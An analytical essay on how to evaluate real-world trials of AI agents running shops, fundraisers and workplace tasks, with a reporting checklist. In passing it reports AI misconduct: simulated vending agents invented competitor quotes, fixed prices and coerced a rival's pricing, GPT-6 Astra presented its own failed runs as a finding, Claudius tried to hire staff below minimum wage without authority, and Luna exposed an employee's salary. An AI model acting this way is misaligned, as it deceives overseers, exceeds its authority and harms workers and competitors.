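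Simulated competition comes a little closer. Sources reports that Claude models running simulated vending businesses invented quotes from competitors and agreed prices with rival agents. Claude Mythos, a more powerful model, made a competitor depend on it for wholesale goods and could then dictate that competitor's prices. But its competitors were other AI agents, which can't sue or complain to a regulator. Better evidence would require tests with real opponents.

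### Why failure can be more informative than success

Suppose that help never makes an agent's results worse. If a shop loses $200 a month with help, its agent would lose at least that much alone. But if the shop makes $300 a month with help, the agent might make $250 alone or lose $1,000. We therefore learn more about an agent's independence from a failure with help than from a success with help, so the poor results of Andon Labs' seven vending machines, which had regular help, are informative.

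The reasoning fails when people restrict what an agent can do. Approval rules can prevent an agent from doing something it would have done well, such as writing to a likely donor or buying stock before the price rises. According to Sources, Andon Labs makes customers call Luna to complete a purchase because it wants them to experience checking out with an AI, though the call isn't technically necessary. If a customer in a hurry leaves instead of calling, the lost sale counts against Luna.

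A failure may also come from an agent's tools. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a November 2026 test that ran models in several software environments. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one environment and 38.1% in another. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the first and lost to it in the second. The choice of model generally affected results more than the choice of environment, but someone who tried only one environment could easily have misjudged which model was better.

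Websites that block bots cause a similar problem. Tekofsky writes that during the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 tried to post on Hacker News and the forum LessWrong and found that its writing didn't look human. This counts against the claim that agents can raise money on today's internet, but it doesn't show whether readers would have found the appeal persuasive.

Testing a human manager under the same conditions would help show whether the set-up caused the agent's loss. If that person also loses money, the agent's loss is weak evidence that it lacks business sense.

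### What the organisers concluded

Although the shop run by its AI agent Claudius lost money, Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon". It argued that better tools and models could fix many of Claudius's mistakes, and that an AI manager wouldn't have to be perfect, just competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases.

This forecast depends on Anthropic's explanation of the mistakes, which it had not yet tested. The shop's loss doesn't support the forecast, because Anthropic reasoned that a failure would suggest that managing a business through AI wasn't yet practical.

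So far that explanation has held up fairly well. The office shop did better after Anthropic changed the tools, procedures and models, and by 2026 Luna was hiring people and setting their shifts. Luna may also be cheap enough, since its AI bill of about $4,000 a month is probably less than a shop manager would earn in San Francisco. But Luna has not always managed well. It approved last-minute requests for time off that left the shop with no staff, so the shop had to close. Kaia Rivera, who works there, told *The New York Times*, as quoted by Entrepreneur, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation". Unlike most middle managers, Luna gets some of its supervision from the people it manages.

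In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that agents were "on the cusp" of roles such as running a business by themselves, but that its own agents still needed a great deal of human support. The second claim is well supported. For instance, when an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. To support the "on the cusp" claim, Anthropic would need to show that the shop could do nearly as well with much less help, and its report describes no such test.

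Andon Labs was more cautious than it needed to be when it concluded in August 2025 that agents were not yet ready to manage businesses over long periods, "at least without significant scaffolding and guardrails". Its agents already had tools, human checks on purchases and regular help, so the company could have said that this support wasn't enough for these models when customers tried to trick them every day.

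According to Entrepreneur, Petersson has since told *The New York Times* that Andon Market is proof that businesses shouldn't give AI full control. That may be good advice, but one shop with an expensive lease and an agent that changed models several times can't prove such a broad claim.

Tekofsky, writing for AI Digest, made the most careful statement about method. She wrote that the Village is "not a lab experiment" that can neatly isolate differences, and compared it to anthropology. She is right, so the fundraisers can't support all the other claims in her article. She says the 2025 models were obviously not better fundraisers than the 2026 ones, which is very likely true, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other tests of the models. She also says that closing the chat lets us see the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities", but the organisers were still steering the agents and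 approving their messages.

### Critics and defenders of public trials

Barmann says Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the start-up behind it, and admits that his own coverage helps with that marketing. He has a point, because Andon Labs makes most of its money by testing models for AI companies, so publicity is valuable to it even if the shop never makes a profit. This is a good reason to let outsiders read its logs in full, though it doesn't mean the logs are false.

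The SFGate reporter who visited the shop in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's headline. A single visit is weak evidence, but the shop's low revenue is consistent with it. The shop took in $20,000 over five months, or about $130 a day, which is less than the price of five of its $28 mugs.

Petersson told Sources that he wants to show people something in the real world that is obviously more than a chatbot. A shop can do that even if it loses money, and a stunt may do it best. But a company that wants to impress visitors will make some choices that spoil the measurement, and requiring a phone call to pay is probably one of them.

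The best defence of these trials is that they turn up problems nobody would have thought to test for. *My pitch for the AI Village* calls the Village a kind of anti-benchmark, because nobody breaks the goal into manageable pieces for the agents. The office shop ran into several problems that a test designer is unlikely to have included, such as an illegal onion contract and a naming vote that accidentally replaced the chief executive.

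The post comes from someone with a stake in the Village, who had suggested the idea to its creators and was giving the project $100,000. The writer argues that the Village deserves about $4 million a year. Commenters replied that this was a lot for what is essentially a test of capabilities, and that AI companies could use such a test as a target for making agents more powerful. One was especially worried about tests that are easy to repeat. This objection is awkward to answer because repeating the same fundraiser many times would make the evidence better. The writer accepts the risk, betting that an informed public is worth it.

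Some of the harms fall on people who benefit little from the research. Entrepreneur reports that Luna posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel and regularly messaged staff late at night and at weekends. Guaranteed pay doesn't make up for that, and an operator should report such harms even if they cost the shop nothing.

### What newer models change

Anthropic has since replaced the models that ran the office shop in 2025, and Luna ran on at least three models in its first five months. The old results are therefore poor estimates of what an agent could do now. Tests from late 2026 give a better idea, although none involves running a shop.

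On 8 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do its employees' work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean the group could safely hand the task to AI.

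The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who relied on that report would have needed a colleague to rescue them, much as the office shop did.

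The group also removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Removing tasks once models can do them makes progress look slower, though the effect here is small. If the chart counted as a twelfth task with full marks, an average of 65% on the other 11 would rise to about 68%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to rate their own output above better work by people. In a shop, an agent that overrates its own work can't judge when to ask for help.

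Agents have improved faster at paid freelance work, from a much lower start. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolding, so better models don't account for the whole increase.

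ShellBench found that even leading agents were unreliable at everyday personal tasks, such as managing a calendar or paying bills. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks, UA.News reports. On one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. A shop whose agent made errors at that rate when paying suppliers would need somebody to check every invoice.

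However, agents can now complete long projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. Agents can test much of this work as they go, because an operating system either starts or it doesn't. A shop gives much vaguer feedback. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and the only sign of a mistake may be an unsold copy.

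Help that depended on a model's memory or arithmetic may therefore soon become unnecessary, so an operator should measure it again with each new model. Other kinds of help will last longer, because a better model still can't carry a crate or sign a lease. The models' habit of pleasing people has also survived several upgrades. Luna was running on Fable 5, a far more capable model than the one behind Claudius, when it told a late worker "no stress". That habit could change too, since Petersson has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money, according to etailment.

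### A one-page reporting checklist

An operator could put everything a reader needs on a single page. The last column gives an invented shop's entries for June.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help log | Interventions, who started them and how many changed a decision | 22 interventions; the agent asked for 9; 4 changed a decision |
| Stopped actions | What staff refused or changed, and the money at stake | Staff refused 3 of 60 purchases, worth $900 |
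| Unpaid labour | Hours missing from the accounts, at a normal wage | 25 hours at $30, or $750 |
| Other costs | Which large costs the accounts include | Rent and AI included; $2,000 of setup work left out |
| Ties to the operator | Sales or gifts from staff, friends and followers | $600 of $3,000 in sales came from the operator's staff |
| Dated changes | Every change to the model, tools, prompts and rules | New model on 9 June; new stock tool on 20 June |
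| Comparison used | What would have happened otherwise, and how the operator knows | A similar shop with a fixed reordering rule lost $600 |
| Result | Profit before and after unpaid labour | $350 profit before; $400 loss after |

These entries support the modest claim that in June the agent's shop, with 25 hours of unpaid help, lost $400, while a similar shop that followed a fixed rule lost $600. They don't show that the agent is better than the rule, because two shops can easily differ by $200 in a month by chance. They also don't show how good the new model is, since it was in charge for only part of June.

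### Rewriting a headline

In August 2026 The Next Web published Stan's article under the headline "An AI store manager just fired its first human worker". A longer title on the web page adds that the manager first needed a reminder of its own rules. The longer title is more accurate, but both versions attribute the firing to Luna, the AI manager. Luna only recommended a dismissal, and did so after a strong hint from Andon Labs.

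The trial would support the headline "AI recommends firing shop worker after nudge from its human bosses", which is only one word longer than the original. The opening paragraph could mention the forgotten handbook and the formal warning that Luna had first recommended.
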